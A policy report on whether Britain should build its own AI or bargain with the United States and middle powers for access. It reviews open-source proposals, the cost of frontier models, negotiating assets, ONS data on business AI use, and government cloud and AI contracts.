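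Killock proposes that Britain rely on a digital commons, a pool of technology that many countries and companies share. It includes open-source software, which anyone may read, reuse and change; open standards, which are published rules that let products from different makers work together; and open hardware, which extends the idea of open source to designs for physical equipment. The best-known example of open hardware is RISC-V, a set of basic chip instructions that any manufacturer can use without paying a licence fee. Killock also wants a rule that software written for the public sector with public money becomes open source.

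Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, shows how open-source software reduces dependence. A ministry can buy support for it from Red Hat in the United States, SUSE in Germany or Canonical in Britain. If Washington barred Red Hat from serving the ministry, its staff could, with some work, move to Canonical's version and keep most of what they had built. No foreign government could take the code away. Whitehall already has a similar freedom with GOV.UK, because GDS published the code and government staff can fix it themselves or hire any company to do so.

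Killock observes that the technology giants develop much of their basic software jointly as open source, and keep private only the parts that give them an advantage over competitors. He sees no reason why governments with similar needs should not do the same. His examples include openEHR, the health-records standard that Public Digital also recommends, and X-Road, a system for exchanging government data.

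This proposal is strongest for applications and the software that runs a data centre. It offers less for chips and models. RISC-V saves a chip designer a licence fee, but somebody still has to design a processor that can compete with Nvidia's and find a factory to make it. A council can download an open-weight model and keep it, but it needs computers to run it, and a few foreign companies pay to train most good open-weight models.

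The Open Rights Group claims large economic benefits. Killock cites European research that every £1 invested in open source returns about £4, and the group's *New report* adds that, according to the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain overpays for cloud services by at least £500 million a year. The first figure is a benefit to the whole economy, which a ministry cannot spend, and the second is money that customers might save in a more competitive market, so neither is an estimate of what the proposal would cost.

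Killock acknowledges that most government systems are proprietary, that replacing them is "potentially a massive task", and that officials will have to keep using some of them for years. Open technology also requires more expertise from the buyer and needs maintenance, and he considers the evidence inconclusive on whether open code is more secure. Unlike Cosine or UKAI's members, the group does not hope to sell anything to the government, but it has campaigned for open source for years and was unlikely to recommend anything else. A Green MP, a Labour MP and a Liberal Democrat peer wrote forewords in support.

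Chatham House similarly warns against purely national projects, which it calls "rickety national silos of technology". It reasons that dozens of countries need the same public-service software and share the worry about their suppliers, so Britain would waste money by building alone. A ministry could follow this advice and still commission plenty of British code, as long as other governments could use it too.

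### Whether Britain can afford the frontier

The usual objection to British AI is that the country cannot spend enough to keep up. Professor Alan Woodward and Dr Andrew Rogoyski made this argument in an August white paper, which the University of Surrey summarised in *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). They say competing directly with the United States and China is "all but impossible" because those countries have invested so much capital, infrastructure and talent. They advise Britain not to try to build its own frontier model.

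Amazon's spending of over €50 billion in France and Spain in 2026, which Bracken cited in his review, is roughly ten times the £4 billion a year in public and private money that the £20 billion letter proposes for Britain. Amazon is mainly a cloud provider rather than an AI laboratory, but laboratories need computing power on that scale and rent much of it from companies like Amazon. The signatories would also divide the £4 billion among electricity, data centres, networks and models, which leaves far less for training.

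Most advocates of British AI can reply that they never aimed for parity. Williamson says so directly, Killock wants control over ordinary software more than a place at the frontier, and the MPs asked for realism. Cosine can't say this as easily, because it bills Lumen Sovereign as a frontier model. It plans to train the model on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol that itself runs on Nvidia chips.

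The reply works well when an older or smaller model is good enough. A council's assistant that answers questions about bin collections does not need the best model. The gap matters much more in cyber security, one of the priorities of the letter's signatories, because attackers can use the newest models. In March 2026, the government's National Cyber Security Centre reported on tests in which AI models attacked a simulated company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half the steps, at about £65 an attempt. A British model eighteen months behind the best would have been nearly useless in that test.

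Woodward and Rogoyski would therefore put additional money into basic security rather than training an advanced model, arguing that this would better protect critical infrastructure. The AI-assisted attacks on record mostly exploited unpatched software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. The two still want Britain to invest in AI, but at a level a mid-sized country can afford and with particular attention to training people.

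Woodward and Rogoyski also compare AI with satellite navigation. Because the United States could deny others its GPS signal, Europe paid for Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. They mean this as a warning to Washington that restrictions push even allies into expensive duplication. Supporters of British AI could take encouragement from it, since a second navigation system is useful even if it is no better than the first. But a country that trains its own model must keep paying to replace it, because a model can fall far behind in eighteen months, while a navigation satellite does much the same job for years.

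Open-weight models seem to offer a cheaper fallback, because someone else has already paid to train them, but Woodward and Rogoyski think this fallback has limits. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own users' access to Chinese open models. If it asked allies to do the same, it would have influence over both Britain's main supply and its fallback. This is probably the best argument for a modest British model, or one developed with other middle powers, even if it is never the strongest available.

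Woodward and Rogoyski would prefer to run frontier models on computers in Britain, so that a foreign company could not disconnect the service. This would require data centres under British control. The Oxford researchers who briefed MPs in July found that the country hosts plenty of AI infrastructure but does not fully control enough of it to rely on in an emergency. The objection to a British frontier model is therefore partly an argument for the other things the £20 billion would buy. Even with the data centres, an American developer would have to provide a copy of its model and the US government would have to allow it, so Woodward and Rogoyski also want Britain to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments.

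## The case for relying on allies and bargaining for access

Opponents of a British frontier model want the country to keep using the best foreign AI and put its effort into securing the terms of access. They rarely argue that it should simply trust its suppliers. Some would bargain directly with American companies and the American government. Others would first join forces with countries in a similar position to gain more bargaining power.

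### Buying the best and using it quickly

The economic argument is the usual one for trade, that a country gains by buying what others make better and spending its own money on what it does well. Britain does not build complete large airliners, but it makes wings for Airbus and engines at Rolls-Royce, and its airlines buy whichever aircraft suit them. Frontier AI fits this argument because much of the cost comes before the first sale. Training an advanced foundation model now costs more than £1 billion, according to ai@cam. An American developer can spread that cost over customers around the world, while a British developer that sold mainly at home would have to recover it from far fewer.

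The best-known British advocate of this view is the Tony Blair Institute, which the former prime minister founded to advise governments. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest statement of its position. It reports that the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and all other countries roughly 10 per cent. It concludes that most countries would gain far more from using AI widely than from racing to train the largest models. In a paper on open-source AI, the institute adds that a country shut out of developing frontier models can still compete in the long run.

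In his foreword to the January paper, Blair also writes that a country without the best systems would be less able to defend itself, grow its economy or run its public services. A government that refused foreign AI to protect its independence could therefore end up weaker.

A hypothetical example shows how much delay can cost. Suppose a foreign model would save a government department £100 million a year from today, while a British one would save £70 million a year but arrive two years later. Over five years, the foreign model would save £500 million and the British one £210 million. If an interruption cost only the lost savings, about £8 million a month, the British model would be the better choice only if the department expected nearly three years of interruptions in that time. The economic argument is weakest for services such as hospitals, where being unable to read scans for a month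 would do much more harm than losing a month's savings.

Song and colleagues accept this point. They want enough domestic computing power to keep health care and national security running if foreign access fails, though they think people often overstate how much is needed. Their seven recommendations include small models adapted to national needs, which is close to what Williamson proposes for the Alan Turing Institute. They differ from him mainly in emphasis, putting secure access to frontier models first.

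Their paper appeared five months before Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models, so they had less reason to dwell on the risk of an ally withdrawing the technology. The institute has also received large donations from Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, an American cloud company that would probably gain if governments took the institute's advice.

### What the suppliers offer

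The American companies base their case on investment and on keeping data in Britain. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and the cloud company CoreWeave promised £31 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure, alongside the Tech Prosperity Deal that the British and American governments announced in September 2025. In October 2025 OpenAI began offering to keep customers' data in Britain, presenting this as an answer to worries in government and other sensitive sectors.

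Suppliers also have a commercial reason to keep serving British customers, because a company that cut them off would lose revenue and alarm its customers elsewhere. That incentive does not constrain the American government, though, and American law may still apply to data stored in Britain.

Song and colleagues are wary of these offers too. They describe a market in "sovereignty as a service", where companies sell local clouds and legal safeguards that give a country the appearance of control while making it more dependent. Their criticism is more persuasive because they otherwise favour using foreign AI.

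### Sovereignty as leverage

In an April 2026 speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, Liz Kendall set out a government position more ambitious than buying access. Kaye reported that she defined AI sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities". She hoped this would make Britain "an indispensable partner" to other countries.

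The idea is that Britain can gain what ministers call leverage by becoming very good at something others need. If foreign companies build their products around it, cutting Britain off would hurt those companies too, so their governments would have a reason to negotiate first.

Kendall's main example was AI chips. She said the market could be worth $1 trillion in the early 2030s, and that a 5 per cent share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue and tens of thousands of well-paid jobs. She promised an AI Hardware Plan for June, and pointed to £400 million the Ministry of Defence had set aside for British innovation. A further £100 million would go to a computing programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, and half of it would pay for a laboratory where start-ups could test new hardware.

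A 5 per cent share of the market would be good for the economy, but it would give Britain leverage only if customers could not get the same chips from other suppliers. The Dutch company ASML has leverage because chipmakers cannot buy the machines that print the most advanced chips from anyone else. Kendall's figures measure sales, and a British chip company could reach them with a product that competitors also sell.

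A country also has to trade on its strengths to secure access to AI. In February, Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* described four routes for countries like Britain: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, share capability with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. For countries that specialise, it recommends concentrating investment in one or two areas and taking powers to block foreign takeovers there. Chatham House says they should then offer that speciality to frontier AI companies in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power.

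Kendall said in July that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and computing power. That is hard to reconcile with concentrating on one or two areas, unless she meant only a foothold in each of the three.

### Who now holds the AI brief

Kendall's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), closed over the summer. On 22 July, within days of Andy Burnham becoming prime minister, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the government would divide up the department's work. Ministers explained the division in a letter in September, and Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department.

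Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, attends Cabinet and works jointly for the prime minister's office and the business department. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, drives the strategy. The centre of government also took over the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and the job of spreading AI through the Civil Service. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, is responsible for AI investment, AI infrastructure and chips. Lisa Nandy's culture department took over cyber security and Bracken's old organisation, GDS.

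This division matters for bargaining because a British negotiator might want to offer an American company the AI Security Institute's expertise, a site for a data centre and a share of the government's digital work, which now belong to three different parts of government. The Taskforce could bring them together. In November 2025, ai@cam asked for a single body to connect decisions on investment, security and purchasing. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that experts disagreed about the reorganisation from the start. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that, on the day of the announcement, peers pressed the new government about its funding and strategy for AI and science.

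The reorganisation also overtook the MPs' *Science diplomacy* report, published fifteen days before the announcement. The MPs had called the government's approach to international science agreements "opportunistic". They also wanted detailed strategies for each frontier technology, with delivery plans, according to Onwurah's statement on Beyond the Vote. The Taskforce goes some way towards a single strategy for AI, but the MPs who wanted one have lost much of their power to check it. In September the Commons turned their committee into a Science and Technology Committee whose official remit covers only the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). Reynolds's department now answers to a committee under Liam Byrne.

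### IPPR's two camps and the missing chokepoint

In *Locked in*, IPPR divides the British debate into two camps. One believes that Britain cannot compete, so it should accept dependence and negotiate the best access it can get. The other believes that Britain can achieve interdependence by spreading its reliance beyond the United States and building technology that other countries depend on.

Powell, Prakash and Jung expect Britain to go on using American frontier models, as the first camp does, and agree with the second that a supplier behaves better when it needs something in return. But they doubt that Britain could control a chokepoint, so they reject the idea that it could create that mutual need alone.

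Critics of Britain's dependence on foreign AI fear that critical systems could be cut off, that the profits from AI could flow overseas, and that Britain could become unable to regulate a dangerous technology on its own terms. A guarantee of access would address only the first fear, and it could make the last problem worse if Britain weakened its own rules in exchange.

A workshop held by Cambridge's ai@cam in July 2025 helps explain why a British chokepoint is so hard to find. The participants, who came from universities, industry, government and civil society, thought Britain was weak in computing power, foundation models, chip manufacturing and energy, and strong in research, talent, data, chip design and regulation. Most of the weaknesses are in things that take years and billions of pounds to build, which is where chokepoints tend to form. Several of the strengths can leave the country,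 since researchers can emigrate and foreign companies can buy start-ups.

Arm is the obvious candidate for a chokepoint, because its designs are in almost every smartphone and in some of Nvidia's processors. But the Japanese company SoftBank owns most of Arm, and Arm's shares trade in New York, so a British minister could not easily use it as leverage in a dispute. Arm's customers could also switch over time to RISC-V, the free alternative that the Open Rights Group recommends.

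Owning a chokepoint doesn't guarantee a country freedom of action. The Netherlands has one in ASML, but American governments still persuaded it to stop the company from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

*Locked in* proposes that Britain manage its dependence on American models together with other middle powers with substantial capability of their own. Such a group might combine Dutch chipmaking machines, Japanese chip materials, French and Canadian models, and British chip design and safety testing. If Washington cut off the group, it would then put at risk supplies that American companies need. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, supports this reasoning, arguing that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that together they can keep some control over their technology. In October, Chatham House's *Can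 the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help bring these countries together.

### What Britain has to bargain with

Britain does hold things that a supplier or an ally would miss, though most of them are awkward to use.

The bargaining asset that advocates mention most readily is the AI Security Institute. Chatham House says it gives Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy". AI companies benefit from its expert testing, as do other governments that could not do the work themselves. But according to IPPR, the United States has asked AI companies to hold back new models from the institute. If they comply, its knowledge will soon be out of date, and Britain would need access to the models to keep the institute useful in bargaining for that access.

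NHS data could be worth more. Chatham House considers it a potentially decisive asset for medical research, but one that separate computer systems and failures of public trust have made hard to use. A company could not easily find another set of records covering so many people under one health service. But Britain can sell this advantage only once, because closing the database does not remove what a model has already learned from the records. The NHS would therefore need to release data gradually, in return for continued access to the company's AI. It would also need patients to agree to their records being used in bargaining.

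Governments could also use public spending to bargain. Song and colleagues advise them to combine their demand, because AI companies give priority to countries that show they will buy a lot. This works best before a government signs a contract, because a department that can't leave its supplier has little leverage over it. The UK government's chief commercial officer conceded roughly this to MPs about cloud computing. Bracken's advice to keep alternatives open is therefore useful to negotiators too.

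Washington has asked Britain to change its tax and regulation. Britain charges a 2 per cent Digital Services Tax on the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million in worldwide revenue from these services and more than £25 million from British users. American governments have objected since 2020 that the tax discriminates against companies such as Google and Amazon. Washington also dislikes Britain's online safety rules.

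The Burnham government said in August that it was willing to discuss the tax. Kirkwood cites a report that ministers would replace it with an international arrangement once one existed, but campaigners fear that ministers will trade it away. The government has also kept its options open on AI regulation. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The letter concerns safety, but a trade negotiator could also offer to drop a policy that is still undecided.

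This is the best evidence that Britain has something Washington wants, and it shows what Britain might have to concede for access. If Britain dropped the tax to keep American models, Washington could next ask it to give up the online safety rules. By then Britain would already have lost some of the digital sovereignty the bargain was meant to protect.

### What the written agreements have secured

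Britain has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Canadian company Cohere. They cover security research, talent, the companies' British operations and the use of AI in public services. None is binding, and ai@cam warns that Britain could do little if a partner failed to deliver or acted against British interests.

The Anthropic agreement did not exempt Britain from the American restrictions of June 2026. The company could hardly have promised an exemption, because it has to obey American law. Even a binding contract would probably not have helped, since courts do not normally punish a company for failing to do what its own government has forbidden. Only the American government could promise to protect Britain from an export control.

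The same people sometimes work on both sides of these agreements. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, which was to run part of Kendall's hardware programme. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. ARIA doesn't negotiate access to Anthropic's models, so the case doesn't prove that Britain got a worse deal, but it suggests that a government bargaining with a few companies may struggle to find experts without ties to them.

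The Tech Prosperity Deal was an agreement between governments, but only a memorandum. It promised joint AI research, closer alignment of policies and standards, help for exports of data centres and AI models, and cooperation on nuclear energy and quantum technology. It soon stalled because the two governments were still arguing about farm products, digital taxes and online safety. Talks restarted in February 2026, but in July Chatham House described the deal as reportedly on hold, and in late October Kirkwood considered it only partly revived. Some of the investment had also gone, with OpenAI pulling out in April.

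Chatham House argues that a strategy of relying only on closeness to the United States "looks less sensible with every passing day". For twenty years, British governments expected that closeness to bring access to markets and frontier technology, shared intelligence, investment and international influence. The two countries still have close commercial ties, but they increasingly disagree about what technology companies should be allowed to do. When Britain banned under-16s from social media in June, the American embassy warned that the rules would burden American firms. Access to AI now also appears to depend on decisions by the president alone.

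Chatham House had a different emphasis in its February paper, where it called deliberate alignment with the United States or China the most coherent strategy for many middle powers. The United Arab Emirates has tried this. Song and colleagues report that it obtained secure access to American computing power by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China. Such a deal is more specific than Britain's memorandum, but it also binds the buyer, and the June restrictions showed that American policy can change quickly. Even in July, Chatham House did not suggest abandoning the United States, since the frontier models and most of the computing power are there.

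ai@cam would change what Britain asks for. Its researchers want future partnerships to require joint development and the transfer of knowledge, instead of providing access alone. If an agreement of that kind ended, Britain would keep engineers who knew how to run the systems and perhaps replace them. Under what the researchers call managed dependence, it would keep very little. Their Cambridge colleague Aleks Turobov, writing for the Bennett School, would also reserve a rising share of the public sector's AI purchases for British firms. An American company has little reason to train future competitors, however, so Britain would have to offer something substantial in return.

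Britain faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in writing to share atomic research, but three years later Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended most of the sharing. The United States resumed close cooperation under a 1958 agreement, signed after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb. Supporters of bargaining can point out that this agreement is still in force, though supporters of British AI can reply that Britain got it only after developing its own weapons.

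### Whether middle powers would share in a crisis

Some forms of pooling are fairly easy because countries lose little by sharing test results or agreeing on a standard. Chatham House recommends common standards for cloud computing in NATO, an idea it credits to David Eaves, so that allies could buy together and avoid depending on a single company. It also suggests that Britain build enough computing power to run its critical AI services and contribute some of the surplus to a system shared by middle powers. In her speech, Kendall mentioned technology partnerships with Germany, France, Canada and Japan, along with cooperation on testing models.

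Sharing scarce computers in an emergency would be harder. ai@cam notes that countries restricted exports of medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that Britain benefited from having AstraZeneca at home. In March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of the company's vaccine to Australia, although the two countries were on good terms. If American AI became unavailable overnight, a French or Japanese minister with spare computing power would face the same pressure to put domestic hospitals first.

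Britain has also lost access to a shared system without hostility from its partners. It helped pay for Europe's Galileo satellites, but had to give up the system's encrypted service for governments and armed forces when it left the European Union.

Middle powers could reduce these risks by choosing carefully what they share. They can safely share open-weight models and open-source software that they develop together, because each country keeps its own copy. But a partner can stop sharing its computers at any time, so each country would still need some of its own.

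A joint threat to Washington would be the most fragile part of the plan. Japan relies on the United States for its defence and Canada sells most of its exports there, so either might accept a private exemption from an American restriction and leave the others to argue alone. Britain might do the same. The partners would therefore need to agree, before a crisis, on what each would withhold and what a country would lose by making a separate deal.

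## How much foreign AI British businesses and public services use

Britain almost certainly uses a great deal of foreign AI, and the arguments for building and for bargaining both depend on this, but nobody has measured it directly. Official statisticians count the businesses that use AI without asking where it comes from, and most of the evidence on public services comes from individual contracts.

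### The official count of businesses

Koopman set beside Bracken's warning the finding that 35 per cent of British businesses use AI. That figure comes from the ONS's fortnightly Business Insights and Conditions Survey, in the round that ended on 28 June 2026, and covers businesses with at least ten employees. Larger businesses used AI more, with the share reaching 49 per cent among those with 250 or more staff. Most British businesses are tiny, so the figure for businesses of every size is lower, at 29 per cent, according to the ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026).

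The survey is voluntary, and 26.7 per cent of the businesses asked responded. The ONS says 38,637 businesses responded, but it normally sends the survey to about that many, so this is probably the number it asked, which would mean about 10,300 replied. A sample of that size keeps chance errors small, but the businesses that ignored the survey may use AI more or less than those that answered. The ONS still classes the results as statistics in development and advises caution.

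It also leaves out several industries, including finance and insurance, energy supply, public administration, defence, and state-run schools and hospitals. The 35 per cent figure therefore doesn't cover public services, which are half of Bracken's warning, or the City's banks, which are probably among the heaviest users of AI in the country.

The survey question also covers more than generative AI. In the ONS (2026) questionnaire, businesses tick the technologies they use from a list that includes text generation with large language models and visual content creation, but also robotics, autonomous vehicles, and machine learning for processing data or images. A biscuit factory that uses a camera to spot broken biscuits therefore counts as an AI user, even if a local engineer trained the system and it has never been connected to an American company's servers.

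Large language models and visual content are the uses of AI most likely to depend on a foundation model. In June, 18 per cent of businesses with at least ten employees used large language models and 16 per cent used AI for visual content. Some did both, so the share doing at least one was between 18 and 34 per cent. The fear that an American company might withdraw its model may therefore apply to anywhere from about half to nearly all of the businesses in the headline figure.

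Most of these businesses do not use AI much. Only 10 per cent of the users said they used it extensively, which is about 3.5 per cent of all businesses with ten or more employees. The average user had adopted 1.6 of the listed technologies, slightly more than the 1.4 in 2023. Many of them could probably lose their AI tools with only minor disruption.

But managers may not know how much their staff use AI. In a separate ONS survey, 55 per cent of workers said they used AI for work or education, and some of them presumably used tools their employer had never approved. Surveys of companies also disagree. The ONS cites research in which senior executives put AI use at 71 per cent of British firms, and the government's *UK business data survey 2026* (2026) found that 82 per cent of large businesses used it, far above the ONS's 49 per cent. The results depend heavily on who answers and what counts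 as AI. The ONS has used the same measure since 2023, so the rise from about 12 per cent to 35 per cent is more dependable than the 35 per cent figure itself.

### Building, buying and using free tools

About one British business in 24 has built some of the AI it uses. Koopman reported that 12 per cent of businesses using AI had done so, and 35 per cent of businesses use AI, which comes to 4.2 per cent of all businesses.

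That result is approximate, but it stays close to one in twenty under either of two other assumptions. The ONS analysis of how businesses adopted AI includes those that were not sure whether they used any. If a further 10 per cent of businesses were unsure, a hypothetical figure, the 12 per cent would apply to 45 per cent of businesses, and 5.4 per cent would have built their own. Koopman also does not say what size of business the 12 per cent covers. If it covers businesses of every size, the result falls to 3.5 per cent.

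Koopman's shares for free tools, bought software and in-house development (45, 43 and 12 per cent) are not a complete division of the market, even though they add up to 100. Businesses could tick more than one answer, so one that pays for one tool and uses another for free belongs in both groups. They could also say that they had outsourced the work to another company.

Businesses that use AI are much more likely to have built their own in some industries than in others. Compare the Cloud's *Nearly half of AI-using retailers now deploy it for operations*, which draws on the same ONS data, puts the share of AI users that developed their own at 14.9 per cent in manufacturing and 5.9 per cent in retail. Manufacturers may have more reason to do so, since a system that detects faults in a factory's products needs data from that factory, while a shop can write product descriptions with a widely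 available chatbot.

### The missing question about nationality

The answers about building and buying don't show which country the AI comes from. A builders' merchant might buy stock-forecasting software from a company in Leeds that trained the model itself. The merchant would count as a buyer of external software, although the AI is British. An engineering firm in Derby might write its own program for drafting safety reports but have it send each draft to an American model. That firm would count as having developed its AI in-house. The 12 per cent therefore can't be read as the British share and the rest as foreign.

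The Derby case is probably more common than the Leeds one. In interviews about the British AI industry for DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, those who described reliance on others said it was especially strong in cloud infrastructure and large language models. Interviews cannot establish how many companies are in this position, but they suggest that customers of British AI companies are often using an American model or cloud indirectly.

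The House of Lords Library notes that 44 of the 50 private companies on Forbes magazine's April 2026 list of the most promising AI businesses had their headquarters in the United States. One, the video company Synthesia, was British. The list measures promise rather than use, and it leaves out public companies such as Google and Microsoft, so the American share of the AI that British customers use could be even higher.

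Asking businesses which country their AI comes from might not solve the problem, because many would have to guess. According to Civo, a British cloud company with a commercial interest in the issue, only 35 per cent of British organisations know clearly where their data is and which country's rules govern it. A manager who doesn't know where the company's data is kept is unlikely to know which AI model its accounting software uses.

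The ONS figures also give every user the same weight. A florist who makes a poster with a free image generator once a month counts as much as a haulage company that plans every delivery with AI. The ONS also asks about investment in adopting AI, with bands from less than £10,000 to £500,000 or more, but the answers don't show how much a business depends on foreign AI. A business could spend the money on training staff in Britain, or rely heavily on a tool that is free. To measure dependence, the ONS would need to ask what would stop working if the tool disappeared, and how long the business could manage without it.

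### AI in the national accounts

On the day City AM published Bracken's warning, the ONS published *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, a plan for how it might measure AI's contribution to the whole economy. The ONS stresses that the plan does not contain official statistics. A thematic account would bring together AI activity that is now scattered across categories such as software, research and computer services. The ONS hopes to decide by March 2027 whether such an account is feasible and worth producing, so an official figure for Britain's AI imports is still some way off.

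The remark Koopman reported from the ONS, that British companies probably license much of their AI, also comes from the plan. She saw the same problem with the specialist chips that AI needs.

Statisticians treat owning a model differently from licensing one. If a British company trains a model and uses it for several years, statisticians can count the cost as investment and the model as an asset. If it pays an American company a monthly fee for each employee, they record the purchase of a service, usually an import. The British company may become more productive either way, but in the second case the model and the profits from licensing it belong to someone else. The ONS, however, based its remark on the nationality of the leading companies, not on a count of licences.

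Such a count would be hard to make. The ONS lists residency and economic ownership among the problems it has to solve. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers in London help to develop Google's Gemini models, but the American parent owns the results. A British customer who pays for Gemini may receive the bill from a subsidiary in another country, such as Ireland, so it is unclear whether to count the purchase as British AI, American AI or an Irish import. The Cambridge economists Coyle and Poquiz list the tracking of AI inputs across borders among the main gaps in economic statistics. Even data centres are hard to measure, because the ONS cannot yet separate investment in them, or their output, from the rest of the economy.

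### Who runs the cloud

Better figures exist for cloud computing, which is how most organisations get access to advanced AI. The House of Lords Library cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had almost two-thirds of the world cloud market in 2025. The eight largest companies, all American or Chinese, had 75 per cent.

Britain's cloud market is probably more concentrated than the world's. The often-quoted figure that the three American companies hold 80 per cent of it comes from the communications regulator Ofcom, which estimated that in 2022 they took about 81 per cent of British revenue from cloud infrastructure (rented computing, storage and the basic software on top). A year later it estimated that Amazon and Microsoft together had 70 to 80 per cent and Google had 5 to 10 per cent. In July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each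 received 30 to 40 per cent of British customers' spending. The 80 per cent figure is therefore about right for infrastructure, though it is several years old and excludes the thousands of finished programs that companies sell over the internet.

These are also shares of spending on all cloud services, most of which have nothing to do with AI, such as renting Amazon's servers to run a company's payroll. Many businesses do not rent cloud services directly. The *UK business data survey 2026* found that 31 per cent of businesses handling digital data kept some of it in a public cloud, while 27 per cent used computers on their own premises. Some businesses using their own computers will still depend on Amazon or Microsoft through the software they buy.

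Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1 per cent, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

### Contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir

The public sector spends £26 billion a year on digital technology, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state*. The committee also criticised the lack of transparency about funding. This partly explains why it is hard to say how much of the money goes to foreign companies, though the largest agreements give some idea.

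Microsoft is probably the biggest foreign supplier. In 2024 the government's purchasing agency agreed five-year terms with the company, covering its office software, cloud services and AI assistant, Copilot. Public bodies spent about £1.9 billion on Microsoft licences in the 2024-25 financial year, or roughly 7 per cent of the £26 billion. Most of that paid for ordinary software such as email and word processing, but a department that already uses Word can easily add Copilot without looking for a new supplier. About 20,000 civil servants tried Copilot in the last months of 2024.

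Amazon has a similar agreement that gives public bodies discounts because the government negotiates as one customer. Each department still signs its own contract. In December 2023, the Home Office, which runs the border and immigration systems, signed a three-year cloud contract with Amazon worth about £450 million.

Palantir's contracts are smaller but more controversial. In November 2023 NHS England chose a group led by Palantir to provide the Federated Data Platform for up to £330 million over seven years. The platform combines information that hospitals keep in separate systems, such as waiting lists, bed numbers and operating-theatre schedules, so staff can see which patients are ready for surgery and where there is room for them. At the end of 2025 the Ministry of Defence awarded Palantir another contract, worth about £240 million, without a competition.

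None of these is purely an AI contract. The NHS platform mainly connects and analyses data, and a hospital could use it without using a language model. The contracts are good evidence that the British state relies on American software but weaker evidence that it relies on American AI, although departments tend to add AI to systems they already have.

Contract values can also mislead, because cost is a poor guide to how badly a service would suffer without its supplier. If the NHS contract runs its full course, it will cost an average of £47 million a year, about a fortieth of the annual bill for Microsoft licences. McCluggage, a former director of the government's IT strategy, argues in *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem* that the fuss about Palantir has distracted people from the software on every civil servant's desktop. He is right about scale, but a hospital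 that plans its operations on a platform costing £47 million a year might suffer more from losing it than a ministry would from losing its spreadsheets.

### The models behind GOV.UK's assistant

The clearest example of foreign AI in a British public service comes from GDS, which Bracken used to run. In 2023 GDS began testing GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that used an OpenAI model to answer questions from the site's guidance. In November 2024 it began a trial of the assistant, still using OpenAI's technology, with up to 15,000 business users. GDS later switched the assistant to Anthropic's Claude models, which it accesses through Amazon's cloud. In January 2026 the government also chose Anthropic to help build a GOV.UK assistant for jobseekers.

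GDS staff wrote the application and can change it, but one American company supplies the model and another supplies the computers. GDS could not keep the present service running without both. If the ONS included public bodies in its business survey, GDS could still truthfully answer that it had developed its AI in-house.

Still, GDS is better placed than the airline in Public Digital's story, because it kept the engineers who understand the system, and they have already replaced one model with another. In Bracken's terms, GDS has capacity. But both models came from California, so GDS is as exposed to Washington as the council with three American models.

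Civil servants use a similar mixture. Humphrey, a set of AI tools that the government introduced in January 2025, helps them with jobs such as summarising responses to public consultations. Government engineers built the tools around models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and departments have paid for the models by usage through their existing cloud contracts. This makes it easier to try another model, but it also hides the cost of AI inside the cloud bill, so a search of public records for large contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic would underestimate how much the government uses their models.

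### What MPs concluded in *Rewiring the state*

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Rewiring the state* on 3 June 2026, after an inquiry into the government's plans for digital services. The MPs feared that reliance on a few American suppliers could leave those plans "at the mercy of foreign actors", according to Radio Royal's *Palantir's role in UK public services branded unacceptable by committee report*. Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026) reported that the MPs thought it would be "irresponsible" to introduce a national digital identity before the government had dealt with this reliance.

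They were most worried about Palantir. They want NHS England to use a break clause in 2027 to end its contract with the company, then either find a British supplier or build a replacement itself. They also asked the government to publish a fully costed plan for the exit by the end of 2026.

The MPs' objection was only partly about Palantir's nationality. They also complained about its work for the American armed forces and immigration services, a co-founder's criticism of the idea of a national health service, and a political manifesto the company had issued. They felt that its values did not match Britain's. Their preference for a British replacement follows from their worry about foreign control, but a British company with the same opinions would presumably have troubled them too, and a less controversial American one might have attracted less attention.

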